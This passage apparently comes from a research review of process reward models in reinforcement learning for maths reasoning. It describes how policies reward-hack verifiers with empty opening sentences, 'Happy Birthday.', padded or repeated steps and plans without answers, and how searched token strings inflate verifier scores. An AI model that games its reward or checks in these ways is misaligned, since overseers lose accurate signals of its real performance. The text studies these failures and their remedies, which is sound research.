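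The search was also harder for Qwen. Because PRMs are causal, tokens at the end of a solution can't raise the score of an earlier step. Tiwari and colleagues therefore placed the tokens between the question and the solution for Qwen, but after the solution for Skywork, right before the only score that counted. With the minimum, a string must also raise the lowest step score in every solution, and the lowest-scoring step can change during the search.

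Testing whether the Qwen model itself is more robust would require using the same aggregation rule and token position for both PRMs.

Some of the larger Skywork PRM's apparent robustness may also come from a weak search. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that its size protects it, but the best single token lowered its average score on the 2024 solutions from 0.287 to 0.222, and 100 tokens did no better than 50.

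### Training a policy on the scores

In the final test, which involved no attacker, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, on the 2024 AIME problems. The only reward was a PRM's score, from the smaller Skywork PRM in one run and the Qwen PRM in the other.

| | Skywork 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Score during training | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | 1.0 within 100 steps |
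| Accuracy on the same problems | Near zero, at most 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the policy wrote | Elaborate but flawed solutions | One empty sentence |

The abstract combines results from the two runs when it reports scores above 0.9, accuracy below 4%, and 43% of the gain due to style. The 43% figure comes only from the Skywork run, where the reported score is "above 0.8".

With Qwen as the verifier, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Other policies have also ended up giving answers that contain no solution. For example, Zhao and colleagues trained a policy with an LLM judge, and it settled on very similar phrases.

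Even an accurate PRM can produce this failure. The opening sentence contains no error, so a verifier that judges only whether steps are correct should give it a high score. When the reward is the minimum step score, adding steps can lower it but never raise it. If the opening sentence scores 1.0 and the policy could continue with ten steps that are each 90% likely to be right, a perfectly accurate PRM would give the longer solution at most 0.9. The policy therefore earns the most reward by stopping after the first sentence. The problem is mainly the reward, which doesn't require the policy to answer the question.

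So the same rule that makes padding useless also makes saying nothing the safest option in training.

The Skywork run is a clearer failure of the PRM itself. Its score is supposed to estimate the chance of success, but it exceeded 0.8 on problems that the policy solved at most 4% of the time.

### How much of the gain was style?

The policy trained on Skywork's scores might have learned to reason somewhat better without reaching correct answers, or it might have learned a style that the PRM scores highly. To find out which, Tiwari and colleagues had the policy's solutions to the 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

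| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |

Training raised the average by 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395. Rephrasing removed 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169 of this, so the share attributed to style is

0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

Tiwari and colleagues call the remaining 57% the content component. This split is valid only if rephrasing removes all of the style and nothing else, and both conditions are doubtful.

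The test doesn't control for the effect of rephrasing on ordinary solutions. If rephrasing also lowered the untrained policy's scores by 0.05, only 0.119 of the drop would be due to the style that the policy had learned, and the share would be 30%. The fixed edits suggest a smaller correction, since rephrasing lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, which would make the share 38%. But the fixed edits were tested on different solutions and with a different PRM.

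The 43% could also understate, perhaps by a lot, how much of the gain had nothing to do with correctness. Rephrasing a sentence doesn't change the number of steps, the order of the argument or any claim to have checked the result. A policy could learn to use all of these to raise its score, and they would count as content here. Since accuracy hardly rose during training, it is unlikely that all of the 57% came from better reasoning. The 43% is best read as the part of the gain that depended on exact wording.

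Still, the drop of 0.169 suggests that rephrasing greatly affects the scores of a trained policy's solutions, though it barely affects those of ordinary solutions. Training may have found wordings that the PRM overrates and that are too rare in ordinary solutions to show up in a test with fixed edits. Rephrasing solutions from both policies and scoring them with the same PRM would test this.

### How much accuracy was there to gain?

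A model this small could hardly have done well on the AIME under any reward, so its low accuracy is weak evidence against the reward used here. The 2024 set has only 30 problems, so each one solved adds 3.3 percentage points.

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same policy with the same algorithm on the same 30 problems. It solved 2.6% before training. Rewarding it for putting the answer in the right format raised this to 5.4%, and rewarding it for confidence, meaning that it spreads its probability over fewer possible next tokens, raised it to 7.2%. So the policy trained on Skywork's scores did a little worse than the one rewarded only for format, though the two teams may have measured accuracy slightly differently.

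Rewarding correct answers doesn't help much more. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO with an outcome reward to the base version of the model, before instruction training. After training on easier problems from GSM8K and MATH, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 0.1% to 4.2%. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5B model at large scale by rewarding correct answers, and it reached 3.5%.

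The same base model can exceed these figures. In *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it went from 0.2% to 11.9% by learning to use tools, and it solved half of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Without tools, training seems able to add little more than a few percentage points.

The difficulty of the problems also makes this an unusually demanding test of the PRM. If each answer has a 2.6% chance of being right, a group of eight contains no right answer about 81% of the time, and more often in practice because the right answers cluster on the easier problems. Most of GRPO's training signal therefore came from score differences between wrong answers, and style can easily determine those differences. Zeng and colleagues found that even training on correct answers fails when the problems are too hard for the model.

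Easier problems would have been much more informative. In the same run by Zeng and colleagues, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 29.6% to 59.0%. If a policy trained on a PRM's scores stayed at 30% there, it would be clear that the scores had failed to produce an improvement the policy was capable of.

The Skywork run shows that the score diverged from accuracy, because a small possible gain in accuracy can't justify a rise from 0.1 to 0.8. It doesn't show that training on the PRM prevented much learning. Problem difficulty is even less able to explain the Qwen result, since a policy that no longer attempts the problems would fail on easy ones too.

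### Are PRMs fluency detectors?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors" and don't really verify reasoning. In an earlier version from 2025, which covered only the fixed edits, they wrote more cautiously that PRMs can overlook errors in solutions that keep a fluent structure. They also soften the claim in their summary for general readers, calling PRMs "more like" fluency detectors than reasoning checkers.

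Injected assumptions lowered Skywork's scores only slightly, and solutions kept much of their score when paired with unrelated questions. The policy trained on Skywork's scores raised those scores through wording alone.

The finding that style edits hardly matter is compatible with the conclusion that PRMs detect fluency, because the edited solutions were all fluent. GPT-4o wrote them and made none of them clumsy or ungrammatical, so a PRM that scored only fluency would also have passed. A better test would compare clumsy correct solutions with polished wrong ones.

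The edit that changes the numbers is stronger evidence, and it counts against the conclusion. It leaves the solution and its fluency unchanged, yet Qwen's average score fell by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45. A pure fluency detector would have given the same scores as before. Both PRMs therefore compare the solution with the question at least to some extent, and Qwen does this very well when the mismatch is in the numbers.

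A preference for good prose doesn't explain the token search result well either. A string of 100 connectors and formatting marks raises the score to 0.924, even though it isn't fluent and a reader would take it for a fault in the text. This suggests that the PRM responds to isolated signs of an argument, which is a cruder weakness.

Qwen might be more accurately described as an error detector that gives a high score unless it detects something wrong. This would explain why rewording has no effect, why contradictory numbers and most injected assumptions lower the score sharply, and why an empty sentence gets 1.0. It also agrees with *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, which traces overcredit to unbalanced training labels. Fluency would then matter mostly because fluent wording doesn't trigger a lower score.

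The description fits Skywork less well. Its score starts at only about 0.1 for the untrained policy's AIME solutions and rises as the policy learns to write elaborate ones. It therefore seems to give high scores only when a solution shows positive signs of success, which can evidently be superficial.

The Qwen PRM's internal features give the fluency view some support. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features, and found that 80% of the features related to reasoning respond to formatting, such as white space, punctuation and unusual characters, and not to mathematical content. But a count of features doesn't show how much each one affects the score. The model also needs to pay some attention to white space to tell where one step ends and the next begins.

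Dontsov and colleagues also found that PRMs help choose better answers from ordinary mathematical models, but don't help, and sometimes hurt, when the answers come from reasoning models, whose solutions contain more remarks about their own thinking. Training a policy on a PRM's scores also moves the policy's solutions away from ordinary ones and towards those the PRM overrates. A PRM that is decent at verifying the solutions it was built for could therefore be poor at verifying the solutions this training produces.

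## What does a policy learn when it is trained on step-level scores?

Policies trained on step-level scores often reason better at first, and some end up ahead of policies trained on correct answers alone. But many later learn empty behaviour, and its form depends largely on how the training combines the scores. Policies tend to write many worthless steps if the scores are added up, and almost nothing if only the lowest score counts.

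The AIME runs in the previous section used problems that the policy could hardly solve, so there was little accuracy to gain. The runs below mostly use easier problems, and most teams also trained a policy on outcome rewards for comparison.

### Adding up the step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with an outcome reward and a PRM's step scores together. The PRM had learned from continuation labels. With C = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward for a solution with K steps was

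R = 5 × C + r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K

minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Before training, the policy solved 24.9% of MATH problems. The outcome reward alone raised this to 30.6%. With the PRM's scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and got worse after that.

In one example, the trained policy had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern." (which scored 0.98), "Establish formula." (0.96) and "Solve." (0.93). Later steps consisted of an emoji (0.20), "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). The total reward was 146.42. No step can score above 1 and a right answer adds 5, so the solution had at least 142 steps.

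This behaviour is unsurprising given the weights, because six steps like "Solve." together earn more reward than a right answer, as do 42 steps that just say "ready".

In Gao and colleagues' example, the PRM gives meaningless repetition a very low score, 0.12. This suggests that it can partly recognise such steps as poor, although they conclude that it can't. Summing the step scores still rewards the repetition, because every score above zero adds to the total. The PRM also gives "Understand pattern." a score of 0.98, but that step contains no error.

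They confirmed the effect by editing a correct solution in three ways: adding nonsense steps such as "done" and "end", repeating a middle step, or repeating the final sentence, which gives the answer. When the step rewards were summed, the first two edits raised the total far above the original solution's.

Two common remedies didn't solve the problem. Subtracting a penalty for each step still left the nonsense and the repeated middle steps with much higher rewards than the original solution. Averaging over the steps favoured the edited solution once it repeated the final sentence often enough, which agrees with the earlier arithmetic for padding.

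### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies of their own. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

r′_k = min(r_k − η, 0)

Good steps then get a score of zero and bad steps get a negative score. With η = 0.5, for example, "Solve." would get 0 and "ready" would get −0.38, so neither could raise the total.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score:

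r′_k = r_k − r_{k+1} for k < K − 1

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets 0 because the outcome reward already covers it. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the new rewards are 0.1, 0.8 and 0. These add up to 0.9 from the first step onward and 0.8 from the second step onward. Each step except the last is therefore credited with its own score, and later steps add nothing to it.

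The table shows the accuracy on MATH of policies trained with an outcome reward plus different versions of the PRM's scores.

| Added to the outcome reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.6% |
| Sum of scores | 11.2% (first epoch) |
| Normalised scores | 29.7% (second epoch), 12.4% (fifth epoch) |
| Clip | 30.3% |
| Delta | 30.7% |
| Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Both remedies prevent the collapse, but neither measures whether a step is useful. Under Delta, "Understand pattern." still earns 0.98, probably more than a difficult calculation would. Under Clip, no step can earn more than zero, so the safest solution is a very short one. The outcome reward, which was applied to every problem here, gives the policy an incentive to continue the solution.

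The PRM's contribution was small. Gao and colleagues trained six policies with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Adding the clipped and differenced scores to the outcome reward raised accuracy on MATH by an average of 0.4 points when the policies always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled their answers, the gain was 1.2 points, and all six improved. The paper's main table shows much larger gains because it compares the policies before and after training. For instance, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct went from 52.8% to 81.2% with sampling, but it reached 80.0% when trained on the outcome reward alone.

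### Counting only the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, list process reward models (PRMs) among their unsuccessful attempts. Reinforcement learning normally adds up all future rewards, and Cheng and colleagues blame this summing for most of the reward hacking. They note that in best-of-N selection, developers often judge a solution by its lowest step score instead. The possible reward grows with the number of steps under a sum, but stays within the range of a single score under a minimum.

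Their method, PURE, trains the policy on an approximate minimum. It multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the worst step:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

Training then adds up these transformed rewards as usual. As T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its reward, so that step and all earlier ones receive the minimum as credit, and later ones receive nothing. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1. With that setting, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give a total of 0.305, close to the minimum of 0.3.

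Because the minimum is only approximate, padding can still raise the total. If the other scores stayed the same, adding 100 restatements that score 0.95 each would raise the total from 0.305 to 0.39. Under a plain sum, the total would rise from 2 to 97.

A nine-step solution from their training shows the difference. The first three steps describe a plan and the other six carry it out, with an error in the fifth step. Their PRM can give negative scores to wrong steps. With summed rewards, the three planning steps get credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the first wrong step gets −1.07. Training would therefore make planning more likely and calculating less likely. With the transformed rewards (T = 1), every step gets a negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the lowest, −0.32.

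They tested this on about 8,000 problems from MATH, using a 7-billion-parameter PRM they had trained on PRM800K. With the sum, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the policy's average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. With the minimum, average accuracy rose to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from outcome rewards alone. On MATH-500, the policies trained with the PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as the policy trained on outcome rewards alone.

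At training step 270, however, the policy's accuracy dropped sharply while its PRM-based reward rose. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only the PRM. The 49.3% comes from the best saved checkpoint, so a developer would need some problems with known answers to tell when to stop training.

### Plans, single steps and "Happy Birthday."

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking. In one, which happened when training summed the step scores, the policy plans but never solves the problem. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps about which identities to use. In the last step, it wrote that adding the results would give the final value, but it never gave that value.

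In another, the policy put its entire solution into one step by leaving out the blank lines where the PRM splits solutions. The cause was the baseline, the amount subtracted from a reward during training to measure whether a solution did better than the others. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step once for every step. Suppose two solutions each have a total reward of 0.3 and this average is 0.1. If one has three steps and the other has ten, the first ends up with 0 and the second with −0.7. They fixed this by calculating the baseline per token instead.

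A solution without blank lines can still be correct, but the PRM can no longer score its parts separately. In the published example, the policy gave the length of a triangle's median as √545, about 23.3, when the correct length is 30.

The third behaviour was the most common when the PRM was the only source of reward. The policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that a causal PRM scores each step without information about whether anything will follow. This is a good explanation for high scores on a sensible opening sentence, like the ones that fooled LLM judges. It doesn't explain why "Happy Birthday." would score well, because that is irrelevant to the question whatever follows. That high score is the PRM's error, though the minimum does explain why the policy wrote so little.

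### Do a few correct answers prevent reward hacking?

Cheng and colleagues also added outcome rewards for a random 10% of the problems. Training with the minimum then stayed stable, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy reached 53.3%, the best result in the study. The run with the sum still collapsed at training step 25.

The five-point advantage over outcome rewards alone comes mostly from AMC23, a competition set with only 40 problems, where the policy solved 33 instead of 24. Without AMC23, the policy averages 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for outcome rewards alone. But for the two other policies, the advantage is still about 3.4 points without AMC23, so the combination seems to help.

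Another run shows that outcome rewards can reinforce bad text too. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores and kept the correct answers for 10% of the problems. At training step 361, long and highly repetitive solutions with right answers first appeared. The outcome reward checks only the final answer, so these solutions received it in full. Training collapsed four steps later.

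They then tried giving no outcome reward to repetitive solutions, but this hardly helped. The policy learned to repeat itself in slightly different words, which their repetition measure couldn't detect. Repetition may also have been only an early sign of the collapse and not its cause.

Gadetsky and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they used the same method with a different PRM, which they trained on PRM800K's human labels, starting from a general 14-billion-parameter model. All three policies trained on its scores learned to write empty or extremely short responses, even when correct answers were available for 10% of the problems. In at least one run, the smallest policy began reward hacking earlier with those answers than without them.

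The size of the rewards may explain this. This PRM gave empty responses a reward of about 0.65. A correct answer added 1, but only on one problem in ten, so solving every problem would add just 0.1 on average. If the lowest step score in the policy's real solutions was below 0.55, writing nothing would earn a higher reward. Whether rewarding correct answers on 10% of problems is enough therefore depends on how highly the PRM scores an empty response compared with a real attempt.

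### A PRM trained without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues mainly wanted to test a PRM trained without human labels or correct answers. They had a language model judge possible positions of the first error in several solutions at once. They used the probabilities the model gave to "+" and "−" after each step to train the PRM to pick the most plausible positions.

With this PRM and the approximate minimum, neither of the two policies specialised in mathematics showed reward hacking during the 532 training steps. The PRM trained on human labels had caused one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to collapse in fewer than 50 steps.

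The general policy, Qwen2.5-7B, did learn to exploit the unsupervised PRM after about 100 training steps. It wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For example, when asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it gave only the two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3. The PRM scored this 0.99, which is fair for a correct step but too high for an unfinished solution.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM to find out why the first two led to different behaviour. They used the usual supervised method, but with labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. The policy trained on this PRM's scores wrote complete solutions in one long step. They conclude that the labels matter more than the training method, because the empty responses disappeared when only the labels changed.

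They classify the lone opening step and the one-step solution as the same kind of hacking, but a policy that stops after the opening never gives the user an answer, while the published one-step solution is complete and correct. The PRMs that led to these behaviors got their labels from the same source, so the training method may also matter.

### Rewards that extra steps can only lower

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changed what the PRM predicts. Their conditional reward model estimates h_t, the probability that the solution first goes wrong at step t, given that it was still right before. The reward for the step is

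r_t = log(1 − h_t)

The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total reward. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of all the (1 − h_t), and that product is the estimated probability that the solution stays right to the end. If the values of 1 − h_t are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the rewards are −0.11, −0.22 and −1.20. Adding a restatement with a value of 0.95 would lower the total by another 0.05.

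They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems without outcome rewards, using either this model or an ordinary PRM. To measure repetition, they counted pairs and triples of neighbouring words:

repetition = 1 − (different sequences / all sequences)

and took the higher of the two values. For "the answer is 8 the answer is 8", four of the seven word pairs are different, which gives 0.43, and the triples give 0.33, so the score is 0.43. Long texts naturally reuse more word pairs, so part of any increase may just reflect length.

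With the ordinary PRM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the repetition score came close to its maximum of 1. In one example, the policy began a problem about an arithmetic sequence correctly, made a mistake in the last calculation and started again. It then repeatedly wrote "Let's solve the first 9 terms:" until only "Let" and "Let9" remained.

The conditional reward model avoided this, and its policy ended up more accurate. Its rewards can't be positive, but that alone doesn't explain the difference. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues took the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores, those rewards couldn't be positive either, and the policy's responses became very short. This makes sense because each additional step lowers the total reward. The conditional reward model creates the same incentive, but its policy kept writing full solutions. The model may score incomplete solutions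 lower because its training ties the step rewards to the final answer.

In another test, the reward was 1 − h_t without the logarithm. This makes every reward positive, so summing the rewards should favour more steps, but the responses got shorter here too. The paper reports length in tokens, not steps, so the policy may have written many very short steps. If it didn't, the prediction based on the sum is wrong in this case.

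### Using step scores only where they are needed

*VeriGate* uses the PRM only on problems where every sampled answer is wrong, because the outcome reward then gives the policy nothing to learn from. When some answers are right and others wrong, it uses only the outcome reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one epoch.

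For step j of solution i, VeriGate adds up the scores of that step and all later ones, then compares the result with the rest of the group:

c_{i,j} = r_{i,j} + r_{i,j+1} + … + r_{i,K}

A_{i,j} = (c_{i,j} − mean of all c) / standard deviation of all c

The paper proves that this removes one incentive for reward hacking. The values of A stay the same if a change in style multiplies all the sums by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each.

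Extra steps can still raise a solution's reward, though. Take two wrong solutions in which every step scores 0.8, one with three steps and one with six. The first step's sum is 2.4 in the short solution and 4.8 in the long one, which become 0 and +1.84 after normalisation. Within this group, training would therefore still favour the longer solution. The restriction to unsolved problems limits the harm but doesn't remove the incentive to pad solutions.

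PRMs are also least reliable on these problems. VeriGate reports that PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but much less well on harder sets. It still reports accuracy gains of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, along with less reward hacking than when a PRM score replaces the outcome reward.

Step scores can also reward steps that are true but irrelevant. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a passage. When the final answer was right, a verifier gave each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the passage supported it and −1 if not. When the final answer was wrong, all the text received the answer's reward instead.

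The verifier's score depends only on the passage and the sentence, not on whether the sentence helps answer the question. A sentence copied from the passage earns +1 even if it adds nothing. Nie and colleagues include a penalty based on information gain to reduce reward hacking. They also cut off the reasoning at an unsupported sentence and have the policy continue from there, which provides a good and a bad continuation of the same text to compare during training.

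This method raised the answer score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, measured by word overlap with the reference answers, from 44.9 to 62.3, while training with GRPO on the final answer alone lowered it to 38.7. The share of answers that the passage supported rose from 66.2% to 79.8% with this method and to 77.3% with GRPO.

### The combination rule or the verifier?

The table lists the main runs. "None" means that the policy received no outcome reward.

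| Run | Verifier | Combination of scores | Outcome reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | PRM, continuation labels | Sum | All problems | Many empty steps |
| Same | Same | Clip and Delta | All problems | Slightly better answers |
| Cheng and colleagues | PRM, human labels | Sum | None or 10% | Plans without solutions |
| Same | Same | Approximate minimum | None | Better answers, then empty or irrelevant text |
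| Same | Same | Approximate minimum | 10% | Better answers; repetition when the PRM's weight was doubled |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | PRM, human labels | Approximate minimum | None or 10% | Empty text |
| Same | PRM, no labels | Approximate minimum | None | Better answers; later one opening step in the general policy |
| Zhang, Shan and colleagues | PRM, continuation labels | Sum | None | Long repetition |
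| Same | Conditional reward model | Sum of logarithms | None | Better answers |
| *VeriGate* | PRM | Normalised sum of later scores | All problems; PRM used only if every answer is wrong | Better answers |
| Nie and colleagues | Check against the passage | Separate reward for each sentence | All problems | Better and more faithful answers |

Cheng and colleagues used the same PRM with different rules for combining step scores. Their policies wrote elaborate plans under the sum but almost nothing under the minimum, so the rule strongly affects how much a policy writes. Gadetsky and colleagues used the same rule with different PRMs. One PRM led to empty text and the other to a correct opening step, so what a policy writes also depends on what the PRM overrates.

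By this reasoning, Gao and colleagues' policy wrote over a hundred steps because its reward was the sum of the step scores, so even very low scores added to it. If the reward is the minimum step score instead, a policy might stop after a correct opening. A better verifier would fix neither problem unless it also judged whether the solution was complete. However, the verifier is simply wrong when it gives high scores to blank text or "Happy Birthday." The one-step solutions in Cheng and colleagues' study came from the baseline, which neither the PRM nor the rule for combining scores determines.

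### How much do step scores improve accuracy?

The table compares policies trained with outcome rewards alone to policies trained with a PRM. The first row gives the six models' average accuracy on MATH, and each other row gives one policy's average accuracy over several benchmarks. The benchmarks differ between teams, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Run | Policy | Outcome reward alone | With the PRM |
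|---|---|---|---|
| Clip and Delta, plus outcome reward | Six models | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| Approximate minimum, PRM alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| Unsupervised PRM alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Unsupervised PRM alone | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3% |
| Conditional reward model alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.7% | 48.5% |

In the lower four rows, the policy trained with the PRM did better even though it received no outcome rewards. The result for the unsupervised PRM is the most convincing, because Gadetsky and colleagues trained each policy three times and the 1.5-billion-parameter one improved on all three benchmarks. Even the PRM that led this policy to write empty text helped at first, raising the policy's average accuracy to 45.8% before the collapse.

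The gain from the conditional reward model is less certain. Much of it comes from two sets of 30 AIME problems. On the 2024 set, the policy trained with this model solved 13 problems, and the policy trained on outcome rewards solved 9. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained a policy on both kinds of reward, it solved only 10, which suggests a lot of chance variation. On the three larger benchmarks, the conditional reward model's advantage was 1.4 points.

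The runs show that training on a PRM's scores can help a policy solve more problems, at least for a while, but not that step scores can replace correct answers altogether. The conditional reward model was trained on labels that other researchers had derived from correct answers, and Cheng and colleagues needed benchmark results to choose a checkpoint from before the policy collapsed.

### Which misleading features do policies learn?

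Policies clearly learn to repeat themselves, pad their solutions or write almost nothing. Several teams measured these changes during training by tracking response length, the number of steps or repeated word sequences, and published examples of them.

It is much less clear whether policies learn confident wording. Gao, Cheng, Gadetsky, and Zhang and Shan and their colleagues don't report measures of phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition". Tiwari and colleagues attributed 43% of one policy's gain in score to style but didn't identify the wording responsible.

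The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Shan and colleagues, who counted reflective phrases such as "wait", "however" and "let's verify" per 1,000 tokens. When the policy was trained with the conditional reward model, these phrases became steadily more common as accuracy on MATH-500 rose. They hardly increased with the ordinary PRM, whose policy collapsed. The count doesn't show whether a check followed each phrase, so the policy trained with the conditional reward model may have learned to check its work or only to sound as if it did.

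The evidence on distractors is weaker still. Policies have produced irrelevant text. In one of Zhang, Shan and colleagues' examples, the policy responded to a problem about who owns diamond rings and golf clubs with line after line about the values of a function f(x), which the problem never mentions. But writing irrelevant text is different from using an irrelevant fact that the problem supplies. Problems in sets such as MATH rarely contain such facts, so the policies in these runs had little opportunity to learn to misuse them.

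Most published examples of reward hacking are obvious, with empty, repeated or unfinished text. A policy that learned to write plausible wrong steps would be harder to spot, because its solutions would have normal lengths and low repetition scores. Falling accuracy would indicate a problem, but not whether the policy had learned to make errors that the PRM misses or had simply failed to learn to avoid them.

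## How are verifiers tested before training, and do the tests predict the damage?

Tests before training can show which mistakes a verifier makes and give some warning of what a policy will learn from them, but they can't yet predict how much harm the training will do. The most direct evidence comes from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), which measured the flaws of seven verifiers, trained a policy on each, and tracked the policy's true score. A formula fitted to the first runs was then applied to later ones, where it predicted almost four times the actual harm for one verifier and almost twelve times for another.

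### The testing procedure

The methods of Shihab and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues together make up a procedure with six stages.

| Stage | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choose edits | Solutions to edit | Weaknesses that nobody thought of |
| Confirm that each edit keeps or changes correctness | Human reviewers or a strong language model | Subtle faults in the reasoning |
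| Score each solution before and after | The verifier's scores | Text that only a trained policy would write |
| Repeat with a neutral edit | The verifier's scores | Weaknesses that the neutral edit also triggers |
| Search for worse inputs | The verifier's weights, or many score queries | Inputs that the search fails to find |
| Train a policy and grade it by a measure it never saw | Score queries, computing time and a second measure | Harm to other policies or on other tasks |

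For the second stage, checking that the final answer is unchanged isn't enough. Shihab and colleagues' reviewers found that the answer was unchanged in 94.1% of the reorderings, but the reasoning was still valid in only 88.7%. A program that compared final answers would have caught only about half of the invalid reorderings. Solutions that a language model has deliberately corrupted also have to read like the originals, or the verifier could recognise them by their style. Shihab and colleagues reviewed 200 such solutions and found that 98% kept the original style and format.

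The neutral edit shows whether a verifier reacts to a particular feature or to any change at all.

A gradient-based search needs the verifier's weights, but a policy in training needs only the verifier's scores, so keeping the weights secret prevents only the gradient-based search. Shihab and colleagues stopped before the policy-training stage and acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might find more weaknesses. With the Qwen PRM, only the last stage of Tiwari and colleagues' tests revealed that an empty opening sentence gets the maximum score.

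The fixed edits all started from a complete solution, so none of them tested what happens when there is no solution. Scoring one opening sentence before training would probably have revealed that weakness. A good test set should therefore include low-effort responses a policy might produce, as well as edited versions of real solutions.

### A task where a program can compute the true score

To measure the harm a verifier does, researchers need true scores to compare its scores with. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer but usually not the reasoning. Arunkumar and colleagues instead used access rules, which determine whether an AI agent may take an action such as sending an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the data contain credentials. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute the decision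 for each one and identify the features responsible.

The policy receives a request, the rules and the decision, and writes a few sentences to explain the decision. The explanation's true score depends on which features it cites. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed. For example, if the only rule is to block requests that send credentials to a public site, the minimal sufficient reason for blocking a request is "credentials" and "public site".

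Let P be the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, and R the share of such a reason that the explanation covers, taking the best match if there are several. The true score is

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites just the two relevant features scores 1. One that cites all ten has P = 0.2 and R = 1, so it scores 0.33. Padding here means citing irrelevant features, and it counts as a fault, much as redundant steps do in PRMBench.

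### Selection error and the signed gap

Arunkumar and colleagues describe a verifier's flaws with two numbers. The first is the selection error, which they calculate from pairs of texts with different true scores:

selection error = (pairs where the verifier prefers the worse text + ½ × ties) / all pairs

The other is the signed gap, the average of the verifier's score minus the true score. A verifier is optimistic if its gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

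Take a verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to settle the decision. If half of all requests with credentials go to public sites, it might score three explanations like this:

| The explanation cites | True score | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and public site | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credentials only | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| All ten features | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The verifier ranks the first two explanations correctly, ties the first and third, and ranks the second and third in the wrong order. Its selection error is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, and its signed gap is (0 − 0.17 + 0.67) / 3 = +0.17.

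The signed gap and the selection error can differ a lot. A verifier that adds 0.1 to every true score has a signed gap of +0.1 but a selection error of zero. This constant offset would do no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward.

Neither measurement requires a policy. For each of 60 requests, Arunkumar and colleagues used templates to write six explanations: the full reason, half of it, all ten features, the decision alone, a wrong decision, and irrelevant features only. The selection error depends on which explanations are included. A verifier that ignores padding would have a much lower selection error if the set left out the explanation that cites all ten features.

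### Training on seven flawed verifiers

Each of the seven verifiers has one flaw:

- Outcome only: it checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons.
- Sufficiency: it checks whether the cited features settle the decision and ignores surplus ones.
- Recall only: it checks how much of the needed reason is there and also ignores surplus features.
- Noise: it misreads whether the text cites each feature, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
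- Coarse: it can't tell certain similar features apart.
- Stale: it lacks one of the current rules.
- LLM judge: Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, identifies the cited features instead of a program.

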